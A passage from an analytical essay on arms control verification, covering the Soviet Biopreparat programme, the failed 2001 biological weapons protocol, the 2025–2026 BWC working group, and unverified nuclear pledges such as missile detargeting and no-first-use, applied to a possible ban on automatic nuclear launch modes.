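Outsiders learned about the rest from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a much larger programme than Western intelligence had suspected, including work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and largely confirmed Pasechnik's account. The convention had therefore been in force for more than fourteen years before other governments had a good picture of its biggest violation.

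### Visits that ended at the military gate

Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts, who knew from Pasechnik what to look for, saw production equipment far larger than the stated research needed and, at Obolensk, near Moscow, a chamber built for testing explosions. Their hosts had had months to clean up and gave an innocent explanation for each item. The experts left convinced that the programme existed, but with little evidence that would have persuaded a sceptical third government.

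President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to offensive work. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that went much further than the convention. Under it, each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time. Visits to military sites would follow once the three had agreed on rules.

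Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in America and Britain, including two owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of these, in Indiana, had begun as a wartime American anthrax plant, which made the Russians suspicious. Pfizer's experience did not improve the American drug industry's view of inspections.

The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites. Russia wanted equal access to a wide range of Western military laboratories, and the talks petered out in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors had seen the civilian half of the Soviet programme, but not the army laboratories that had run the other half, including the one in Sverdlovsk. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and nobody can settle the matter by inspection.

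The visits worked best for learning about a programme the host had already partly admitted. They were much less useful for showing that the programme had stopped, because a visitor who finds an empty fermenter (a tank for growing bacteria) can't tell whether it will still be empty next year.

### Twenty-one measures and no single answer

While these visits continued, the parties to the convention looked for a method that could apply to all of them. In 1991 they appointed a group of government experts, nicknamed VEREX, to decide whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures.

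Some verification methods work at a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting data on trade in equipment, requiring declarations, and watching from satellites. Others require a visit, during which inspectors might interview staff, check the accounts, identify key equipment, take samples, examine medical records, or leave monitoring instruments behind.

Each measure had a weakness. Satellites cannot see what grows inside a building, and staff can rehearse their answers. A sample can identify a bacterium, but a vaccine plant may have a legitimate reason to hold it. A plant can also sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful. For instance, a factory might declare that it makes animal vaccine. If its accounts show no customers, its staff have been vaccinated against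 a pathogen the product does not contain, and its equipment can dry bacteria into a fine powder, these facts together cast much more doubt on the declaration than any one of them would alone.

UN inspectors in Iraq soon gave an example. Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that. The inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Faced with this gap, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, and it admitted the weapons themselves after a senior official defected the following month. The inspectors had compared purchase records with a plausible need, which is close to what Article I requires, and had not found a weapon. However, they had powers that no ordinary treaty would grant, because Iraq had just lost a war.

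### What the 2001 draft would have required

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group began work in 1995. By the spring of 2001 it had a long "rolling text" full of disputed passages in brackets, and its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise of about 200 pages.

Under the compromise, every state would have had to declare its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its main vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous germs. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to declared sites chosen at random. The visits would have been short, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much the teams could see. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, other states could have asked for clarification, and eventually for a visit.

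The draft also provided for investigations when one state accused another. Inspectors could have gone to the site of a suspicious outbreak, or to a suspected laboratory whether or not its owner had declared it. Investigating a laboratory would have required approval from a majority of the organisation's executive council. The inspectors would have worked under managed access rules.

Such a protocol would have made another accident like Sverdlovsk much harder to explain away. Inspectors could have interviewed doctors and taken samples within weeks, and a government that refused would have openly breached a clear duty. The protocol would have been much less effective against a small, careful programme that had no accident.

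### The American refusal and its critics

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that further editing would not change this. CBW Events (2022) points out that the United States was rejecting both the rolling text and the chairman's compromise. The group needed consensus, so the negotiations stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference meeting at the time broke off for a year.

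Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could do illegal work at an undeclared site or hide it among legal work at a declared one. He also argued that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which germs American troops had no protection against, and visitors to a drug company might learn how it grew a valuable strain, which is often a more important secret than the strain itself.

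Critics answered the first half by arguing that a protocol can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. An example with invented numbers shows where each side was right. Suppose random visits reach 5% of declared sites each year, and visitors to a disguised weapons plant notice something wrong half the time. Each disguised plant then has a 2.5% chance of being exposed each year.

| Hidden programme | Chance that random visits expose some of it |
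|---|---|
| 40 plants, all declared as civilian | 64% in one year |
| One laboratory, declared as civilian | 2.5% in one year, 22% in ten years |
| One undeclared laboratory | None |

Biopreparat resembled the case in the first row of the table. Its sites had civilian cover stories, so the Soviet Union would have had to either declare them or explain why such large plants were missing from its declarations. The critics had a good argument about programmes like this. The Americans were closer to right about the other two rows, where only an accusation by another state, probably based on a leak, could have led to an inspection.

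Critics answered the second half of the American case with examples from practice. Britain and several other states had held trial inspections at vaccine and drug plants, and reported that inspectors could learn a good deal without seeing commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, and its inspectors regularly visited American chemical factories under rules that the American chemical industry had helped write and had supported. The critics also complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the text by resisting more searching visits, and that the United States was now rejecting it as too weak.

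The comparison with chemical weapons is only partly convincing. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs tonnes and requires particular ingredients that inspectors can trace through records. A state can grow a biological agent from a single vial and destroy the batch with heat when inspectors announce a visit. Chemical inspectors also work from lists of specific substances, which Article I of the biological convention deliberately avoids.

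The United States did have the kind of secrets it said it wanted to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several classified American biodefence projects. In one, called Bacchus, a Defense Department team bought ordinary equipment on the open market and built a small plant in Nevada that could have produced anthrax. The team made only harmless substitutes, to learn what a terrorist could do and what signs such a plant would give off. In another, the CIA built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some arms control lawyers thought that building a bomblet broke Article I whatever the reason, and foreign visitors would probably have agreed with them.

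Bacchus supports both sides of the argument. The plant was so small and ordinary that a random visit would probably have missed it, as Mahley's case implied. But a government that runs such projects and leaves them out of its annual reports has another reason to oppose inspections besides doubting that they would work. Mahley's two objections are consistent, because inspectors who learned nothing about cheating might still learn a lot about defences, but they are also convenient for such a government.

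### A working group on strengthening the treaty

For two decades after 2001, the parties largely avoided discussing verification. The 2022 review conference broke what its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, called "a 21-year-old deadlock" by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics, and its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces this mandate, which requires the group to decide everything by consensus. The 2022 decision also left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate in place, so that body, which the United States abandoned, still legally exists.

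The American position then appeared to change. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump announced an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the proposal "brilliant". He saw a political opportunity in it, though he knew of no expert who expected AI alone to solve the verification problem. Some of those experts doubt that true verification is possible by any means, because the same equipment can make both medicines and weapons.

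*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a specialist blog about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that the White House and the State Department published no document explaining the idea. The United States also submitted no paper on it to the working group in December 2025. Instead, it held a lunchtime event. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench notes that he did not discuss verification until the last paragraph of his remarks, and did not connect it with AI.

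These are reasonable uses. An AI that compared purchases of growth medium with hospitals' needs across a hundred countries would do what the inspectors in Iraq did, but faster and before a war. But it could use only the data that states and companies supplied, and a government running a secret programme would try to keep its purchases out of those data. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event on AI tools. The event description on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) distinguished practical near-term uses from opportunities "once AI models are more mature" and better data are available.

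Meanwhile the working group missed its first deadline, December 2025. By the last evening, the delegates had reached only page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025) and had agreed on about half of the text. The annual meeting of the parties, due to start the following Monday, lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

The August 2026 session went better, after a bad start. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how delegations accepted paragraphs in informal talks but refused to confirm them in the full meeting, until the chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier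 sessions.

By the end of the week, a Dutch diplomat had found a compromise on part of what future verification talks should cover. It follows the structure of Article I, with one item on banned activities, one on germs and toxins and their quantities, and one on equipment and means of delivery. A United Nations transcript of the meeting shows that nobody objected. When the session closed on 21 August, 93.5% of the report had been agreed, either formally or provisionally in informal talks.

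That figure overstates the progress. Even the formally agreed paragraphs depend on agreement to the whole document, so a single refusal at the end would undo them. Much of the agreed text concerns training, staffing and scientific advice, while the remaining few per cent included some of the hardest questions, such as when the new bodies would need consensus and how far states may restrict exports of biological equipment. Bencini warned the delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports, thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice.

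The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to settle the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention still had no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any report the delegates adopt goes to the parties' review conference in 2027.

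### What the new text would verify

Even if every party accepts the report, that alone will not establish any verification. The chairman's draft of October 2025 proposed another working group, on compliance and verification, to develop measures that could provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". The group would consider declarations, on-site and off-site methods, ways to investigate accusations, and whether to create a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. Governments would then have to negotiate and ratify any binding agreement.

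| | Convention as it stands | Draft protocol of 2001 | Working group's draft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, not legally binding | Binding, for the most relevant sites and programmes | More help with annual reports; talks on binding declarations |
| Routine visits | None | Short visits to randomly chosen declared sites | Voluntary trials; talks on visits |
| Investigations | Only through the Security Council | By a new organisation, if its council agreed | Talks on faster investigations |
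| Permanent staff | Four | A full international organisation | Seven; talks on an organisation |

Before 2032, the draft report would encourage states to test inspection methods with their own industries and share the results, and it would create a standing body to review new science. Both measures could make a later protocol better than the 2001 version. But a state that wanted to hide a weapons laboratory in 2027 would still face the same rules as in 1975.

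### How command software compares

A biological weapons programme and an automatic launch mode are both small enough to hide. Bacchus fitted into a modest building, and the launch rule could be written in a few lines. Both are made of parts that a state may lawfully own. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a nuclear explosion detector can alert an officer or trigger a launch order automatically. Inspecting either could also expose secrets unrelated to cheating, such as which diseases an army cannot treat or which command post takes over if the capital is destroyed.

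The Soviet violation nevertheless left more evidence than a software violation would. It needed tens of thousands of people, dozens of sites and a steady supply of equipment, all of which defectors could describe. It also used pathogens, which escaped. A programmer could connect a warning computer to an order unit without needing growth medium, vaccinating anyone or making sheep sick downwind. Western governments took more than fourteen years to understand Biopreparat, so they might never learn of an automatic launch mode.

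On the other hand, inspectors would have an easier question to answer under a ban on automatic modes. Under Article I, they have to decide why a state holds anthrax, and they could see every flask in a plant, read every notebook and still disagree about the state's intentions. For a command system, they would have to decide whether a launch order can go out without a human act. With complete access, they could determine that from the system's code and wiring, whatever its owner intended. Mathematical proof can help them check a program, but it cannot establish how a vaccine plant will be used in the future.

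Verifying command software would also mean checking fewer places than verifying a ban on biological weapons, but getting into them would be harder. Thousands of hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies around the world have equipment that could grow dangerous bacteria, and any biological protocol has to decide which of them to cover. Only nine states have nuclear command systems, each with a limited number of machines that can issue a valid order. Yet inspectors can enter a brewery, while the places that matter for nuclear command are among the hardest in the world to enter, and the state may not admit that some of them exist. The visits under the 1992 statement failed over this kind of access, when the inspectors had finished with the civilian sites and asked to see the military ones.

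Private industry also makes the politics different. Drug companies had commercial secrets to protect and allies in Congress, and their opposition helped defeat the 2001 protocol. Nuclear command systems have contractors but no customers, so there is almost no commercial objection to inspecting them. Generals have a stronger objection because a leaked chain of command might invite a surprise attack, which is worse than the large financial loss a company might suffer from a leaked production method.

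Software is easier to copy than a biological weapon. Germs multiply by themselves, but turning them into a weapon takes equipment and practical skill that scientists learn in the lab. Anyone can copy a program perfectly in a second and delete it just as fast. Removing an automatic mode during an inspection would therefore achieve less than destroying Stepnogorsk, which American contractors helped to dismantle and which nobody could have rebuilt quickly. This difference may be shrinking. Meyer opened the August 2026 session by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and people can copy such designs like any other file.

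The bans on biological weapons and on automatic launch may be most alike in how little a state seems to give up by accepting them. Nixon thought that nuclear weapons already did anything useful that germs could do, and officers in a protected bunker can already do most of what an automatic mode could. This is the best reason to expect states to comply with a ban on automatic launch without inspections. But the Soviet leadership judged the same biological weapons differently, and built Biopreparat, a secret weapons program, despite having signed the convention.

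## Nuclear pledges that were never verifiable

Many arms control agreements, like the Biological Weapons Convention, have no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight of any kind.

The analysis sorts agreements into four categories. Under *verified compliance*, an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency has access rights and can confirm what states say. Under *demonstrated compliance*, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Under *consultation*, a party can raise a concern, but no binding procedure follows. The fourth category, which is the largest, contains agreements with none of these arrangements. The Biological Weapons Convention falls somewhere in the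 middle because it has a duty to consult and unchecked annual reports.

States agreed to independent verification mostly in the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements that included it in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

The 40% is a share of agreements, so a minor local arrangement counts as much as a treaty on thousands of warheads. The analysis did not examine whether states kept their word. Even a count of violations could mislead, because states tend to insist on inspections where they expect cheating and to skip them where nobody has much reason to cheat. Unverified agreements might therefore have the better compliance record even if inspections work well. Inspections also do not guarantee that a treaty lasts. The INF Treaty had very intrusive inspections until 2001, and it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying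 a banned missile.

Three nuclear pledges are similar enough to a ban on automatic launch to be useful in judging whether states keep promises that nobody can check.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May their long-range nuclear missiles would no longer have targets. The declaration, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), promised that the two countries would stop operating their nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that February, and China and the United States did so in June 1998.

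Detargeting pledges are the closest precedent for a ban on automatic launch modes, because they concerned a setting in command and missile computers. Deleting a missile's target doesn't change anything on the outside of the missile.

According to FAS, three of the four types of American missile held no target information. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force gave it targets in the open ocean. Crews could restore the real targets in seconds or minutes.

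Bruce Blair, who had revealed the purpose of the Perimeter test, told a congressional subcommittee that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory (Blair, 1997, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*). He said the General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile within ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network called Signal-A. Ten seconds is about half a per cent of a missile's flight time to the United States. Blair added that American missiles could be re-aimed just as fast.

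The agreement did not provide for verification, and Blair said that nobody outside Russia knew for sure what the Russians had done. Some Russian analysts had raised the same objection before the deadline, according to The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*.

Visiting Russian command centres would not have done much to verify where the missiles were aimed. In October 1997 General Eugene Habiger, the commander of American nuclear forces, got an unusually close look at the Russian command system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes* (1998) records what he told reporters about it. He saw command centres at every level, from the national one down to the cab of a mobile missile, and his hosts answered all his questions. The head of the Strategic Rocket Forces showed him a computer screen that listed the location of every nuclear weapon in his command. Habiger could not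 read Russian, so the general told him what was on the screen, "and as a very senior officer in the Russian military, I believed him". Habiger had come to see how Russia guarded its weapons, not where it aimed them. But even a fluent reader of Russian could not have verified the targets from a screen, because it could be programmed to display "zero flight plan" wherever the missile was aimed.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), defenders of the agreement argued that it symbolized how far relations had improved and that, in practice, it would keep a missile launched by accident from hitting a city or a base.

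Blair disputed the practical claim only for Russia. He said an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, but a Russian one would switch at launch from its zero flight plan back to its main wartime target, perhaps Chicago or London. If he was right, both governments had kept the same promise, but only the United States had made an accident less deadly. The difference lay in what the missile's software did when it had no current target, which only someone with access to the code, or to an insider's account of it, could establish.

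Neither version helps with a false alarm. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, considers this the hardest kind of accident to prevent, because the leaders would do everything they would do in a real attack, including restoring the targets before launching. He found no sign that detargeting had changed how either side prepared to launch on warning.

Russia probably kept its promise, but the declaration covered only the peacetime setting, not the ability to change it. A similar ban on automatic launch would let a state build the mode and keep it ready, as long as nobody switched it on. General Korobushin said the Soviet Union had this arrangement.

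At a ceremony in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. Inspectors could have checked that by looking at the missiles. The Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles* reports that his aides quickly explained he had meant only to stop aiming the missiles at those countries, and that the White House spokesman called this "a confidence-building measure".

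### Thousands of weapons withdrawn without a treaty

A little over two years before the detargeting agreement, Washington and Moscow made a much larger unverified promise. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields. It would also remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two thirds. Bush said he would do this whatever Moscow did, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to join him. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed them in January 1992 with somewhat deeper cuts.

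Both sides had their own reasons to hurry. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018), the failed coup of August 1991 had made Washington worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Moscow was worried too, because an armed wing of the Popular Front of Azerbaijan had tried to seize some of these weapons, and the Soviet military had already begun moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics. American commanders saw so little use for their own tactical weapons that the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed giving up all those at sea. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage, and the United States did not retire those until after 2010.

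Gorbachev also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

The initiatives led to large cuts, but nobody knows exactly how large. The NTI, a Washington research organisation, estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn. Sokov and Potter put the total reduction at 25,000 or more, mostly dismantled, and call the cuts deeper than any treaty has achieved. The two estimates may count different things, but no official figures can settle the difference, because the presidents stated the cuts in their speeches as shares instead of numbers and neither side declared how many weapons it started with.

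In 2004 Russia said it had reduced its tactical weapons by 75%. An unofficial estimate puts the Soviet stock of 1991 at almost 22,000, so about 5,500 would have remained. If the stock was actually 15,000, the same cut would have left 3,750. The two governments exchanged percentages for a while through a NATO-Russia council, but stopped after the war in Kosovo in 1999.

The best evidence that Moscow acted on its promise comes from Ukraine and Belarus, newly independent countries whose own officials could notice whether the weapons had gone. Between 2,800 and 4,200 tactical weapons left Ukraine for Russia, according to RFE/RL's *How Russia Neutralized Ukraine's Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, which includes an interview with the former head of Ukrainian military intelligence. The last tactical weapons in Belarus left by May 1993. It is much less certain what happened to the warheads after they reached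 Russia.

The United States finished its part in 2003, five years late, mainly because it could not dismantle warheads faster. Russia missed its 2000 deadline. In October 2004, six months after reporting that the work was "almost complete", it announced that it no longer felt bound and called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill. It seems to have kept destroying weapons anyway. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, whose directorate guarded the warheads, said that Russia had finished eliminating those for ground-launched weapons and that the 75% cut exceeded the 64% it had promised. Sokov and Potter think Russia probably completed its pledges two or three years after saying it was no longer bound by them.

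Some later disputes were about what the words meant. The United States took "central storage" to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. Russia took it to mean any store run by Verkhovtsev's directorate, which could be on a naval base. Better satellites would not have resolved this, because the two governments could have looked at the same photograph of a bunker and disagreed about whether it counted as central storage. Verkhovtsev added that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

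Other disputes were about facts. By 2020 the American government had concluded that Russia was keeping nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles, despite having promised to eliminate them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* notes that an American report two years later found Russia in line with the initiatives. With no inspections, American officials had to rely mainly on intelligence and on what Russian officers said in public. In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said the initiatives "remain fully relevant" and that Russia kept its remaining tactical weapons in central stores on its own territory. But NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* notes that Russia reportedly deployed some in Belarus five years later.

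Still, the Pentagon now estimates that Russia has at most 2,000 tactical warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. Even if Russia broke part of its promise, it gave up most of a stockpile that no treaty required it to reduce. At a United Nations seminar, Handler (2001), a researcher at Princeton, described the initiatives as "Not treaties, but also not empty promises", which seems fair.

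### A promise that few in the West believed

In June 1982 Leonid Brezhnev sent the United Nations a message that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons" (Time, *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*). He challenged other states to do the same. The United States refused because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

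Outsiders could see Soviet missiles, but before a war they could not check the promise that Soviet leaders would not fire them first. American analysts therefore judged the pledge by the Soviet forces, which looked alarming. The Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles, and some intelligence projections had the total reaching as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The actual number in 1990 was 6,612, according to the count printed with Habiger's remarks in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

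The CIA took a more careful view of Soviet plans than the public debate did, but it did not take Brezhnev's pledge at face value. CIA analysts judged in *Warsaw Pact Tactical Forces* (1985) that Moscow would order its nuclear forces in Europe to make their final preparations before conventional fighting began. In a 1986 assessment, the agency concluded that Soviet leaders would use nuclear weapons first only to forestall a large NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat, and that their planners thought defeat unlikely. Striking first to forestall a NATO strike would still have broken the pledge.

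Evidence released since then suggests that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war more than many Americans believed. In 1972 they heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would have killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. Burr and Savranskaya, citing interviews by John Hines and his colleagues, report that a 1968 Defence Ministry study had already found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Podvig concludes that in 1982 the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to launch a first strike on American strategic forces, so the pledge matched its actual position on attacking those forces.

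Podvig finds it unclear whether the pledge covered short-range weapons in Europe. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes a 1964 Soviet war plan, found in a Czech archive, that assumed NATO would strike first and called for Warsaw Pact armies to advance as far as Lyon within nine days. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* cites the Eastern European documents as evidence of a plan for preventive or pre-emptive nuclear attack that lasted until 1986. That year the Polish leader, General Jaruzelski, told Gorbachev that nobody should expect to "sip a cup of coffee in Paris after five or six days" of nuclear war.

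These readings partly conflict, but each could be right about different weapons. A plan that begins with a NATO attack might reflect what Soviet generals expected, or it might be a euphemism for an attack of their own. The documents that could settle this are in Moscow archives that remain largely closed.

Behaviour in a crisis is hard to interpret for the same reason. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs, according to intelligence records published by the National Security Archive. A force would do this whether it meant to strike first or expected to be attacked.

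Russia openly dropped the pledge soon after the Cold War. Blair traces the change to a draft military doctrine of May 1992, which the government confirmed in November 1993. In 1982 the pledge had constrained Moscow little, because the Soviet army was strong enough to expect victory in Europe without using nuclear weapons first. The Russian army was no longer that strong, so the pledge had become a serious constraint.

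The Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons, so it never broke the pledge. But the United States, which had made no such promise, did not use them during those eleven years either. The absence of a nuclear attack is therefore not evidence that the pledge restrained anyone.

The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first did little to reassure the West. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) compared how adversaries reacted to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges, and found that they believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly good or when the state's military was unable to use nuclear weapons first against them. The Soviet Union met neither condition in 1982. China's pledge has done little more to reassure the Pentagon. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it has not led the United States to soften its nuclear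 posture "one iota", and a government can reverse such a policy overnight.

*It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* suggests that a state can back a no-first-use pledge by giving up the weapons it would need to destroy an enemy's arsenal before the enemy could launch it. Other states could then see at least part of the evidence for the pledge. An automatic launch mode has no comparable hardware for a state to give up.

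### Conditions that went with compliance

The table compares the three pledges on four conditions that might explain why states kept them.

| | Missile targets, 1994 | Tactical weapons, 1991 | No first use, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what the state gave up | Almost none | Low at first; Russia later valued its remaining weapons more | Low for the Soviet Union, high for Russia |
| Signs others could see | None | Some, especially outside Russia | None before a war |
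| Did the other side do the same? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time needed to reverse it | Seconds | Years for destroyed warheads, much less for stored ones | One decision |
| What happened | Probably kept, but nobody could confirm it | Mostly kept, with disputes | Never put to the test, then dropped |

The best-supported explanation for why states kept these pledges is that what they gave up had little military value to them. Russia abandoned its no-first-use pledge when the option of using nuclear weapons first became more valuable to it. But what matters is how much the state itself values what it gives up, and rivals can misjudge that, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

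Visible signs helped outsiders find out that tactical weapons had left Ukraine and Belarus, but Moscow wanted those weapons back for its own safety and would probably have moved them even if outsiders couldn't tell. Without such signs, a pledge can look more successful than it was. If Russia had secretly left half its missiles aimed at American cities after May 1994, the detargeting agreement would look just as successful today.

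Reciprocity seems to have mattered more for making these pledges than for maintaining them. Gorbachev answered Bush's pledge within days, but the United States kept dismantling its weapons for years without knowing how many Russia had destroyed. Brezhnev's successors left his pledge formally in place even though the United States had made none in return.

A promise is easy to keep when it can be quickly reversed. If a state can re-aim its missiles in ten seconds, it gains almost nothing by cheating in peacetime, and its rival gets almost no benefit from the promise in a crisis. The most lasting achievement of the three pledges was the destruction of thousands of warheads, which neither side could quickly undo.

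Three cases cannot support much more than this. The table lists more conditions than pledges, so several explanations fit equally well. The two most successful pledges also date from 1991 to 1994, when relations between Moscow and Washington were unusually good, which might explain both why the pledges were made and why they succeeded. Even if all three pledges counted as successes, that would be a small sample. If states broke half of all such pledges, three chosen at random would still all hold one time in eight.

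A ban on automatic launch would most resemble the detargeting agreement. The mode is probably of little value to its owner, shows no outward sign and can be switched on in seconds. Several nuclear-armed states have already made similar promises about human control. If the detargeting agreement is a guide, states would probably leave the mode off in peacetime, and the promise would be least reliable in a crisis, when a leader who feared losing the capital might switch it on.

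## What a pledge without verification can still achieve

If states would mostly leave an automatic mode off in peacetime anyway, a promise to do so is either pointless or easy to keep and worth having. The last premise of the argument against verification is that states should not rely on a ban that nobody can verify. A state relies on a rival's promise when it gives something up or relaxes its precautions because of that promise. It can also make its own promise and welcome the rival's without doing either.

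### What Lin advises instead

Lin divides the dangers of AI in nuclear forces into two groups in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. In the first, a rival uses AI to get better at destroying a state's weapons before they can be fired, for example by finding its submarines. The state can remove that danger only if the rival holds back, and the rival will want the same in return. Each side would then give up useful capabilities without knowing whether the other had done so. Lin advises against relying on agreements to deal with this group of dangers.

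The second group of dangers comes from a state's own unwise use of AI, and Lin thinks a state can deal with these alone. He lists six signs that a use of AI is less risky, and says that the more of them a use has, the more sense it makes. The table applies them to an automatic launch mode and to one of Lin's examples, predicting when parts need replacing.

| Lin's sign of lower risk | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Automatic launch mode |
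|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | No |
| People can check the output against known facts | Yes | Hardly, since there are no real attacks to compare it with |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes | Only if the state can disable missiles in flight |

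By these criteria, a state should refuse an automatic mode in its own interest, whatever its rivals do. Lin's argument against unverifiable limits therefore applies much more strongly to a treaty on hunting submarines with AI than to a ban on automatic launch. He also sees value in pledges, calling the existing statements on human control "useful and helpful" and complaining only that they do not go far enough.

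But if a state manages its own risks without promising anything, its next government can change the policy without telling anyone.

### What a promise changes at home

A public promise might make that change of mind harder. It could shape a state's laws, contracts and training, give insiders grounds to object, and make the consequences worse if the state is later caught lying. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

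An unverified pledge is most useful when it leads countries to pass their own laws. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to ban the weapons within its own territory. Britain did so in 1974, before the convention took effect, and made developing them a crime punishable by life imprisonment. The United States passed a similar law in 1990. An official in either country who restarted a weapons programme would risk prosecution at home, even without foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union had the same duty under the convention but built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, anyway, so the effect of a pledge probably depends on whether a country's courts and legislature can restrain its government.

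Something similar may have happened with human control. The US executive branch made its pledge in 2022, and Congress wrote a version of it into section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The order of events suggests influence but does not prove it, since a national commission had recommended the principle before either acted. Section 1638 also states a policy without forbidding anything outright. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Still, the pledge has outlasted the administration that made it. The Arms Control Association notes that the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, though in looser words.

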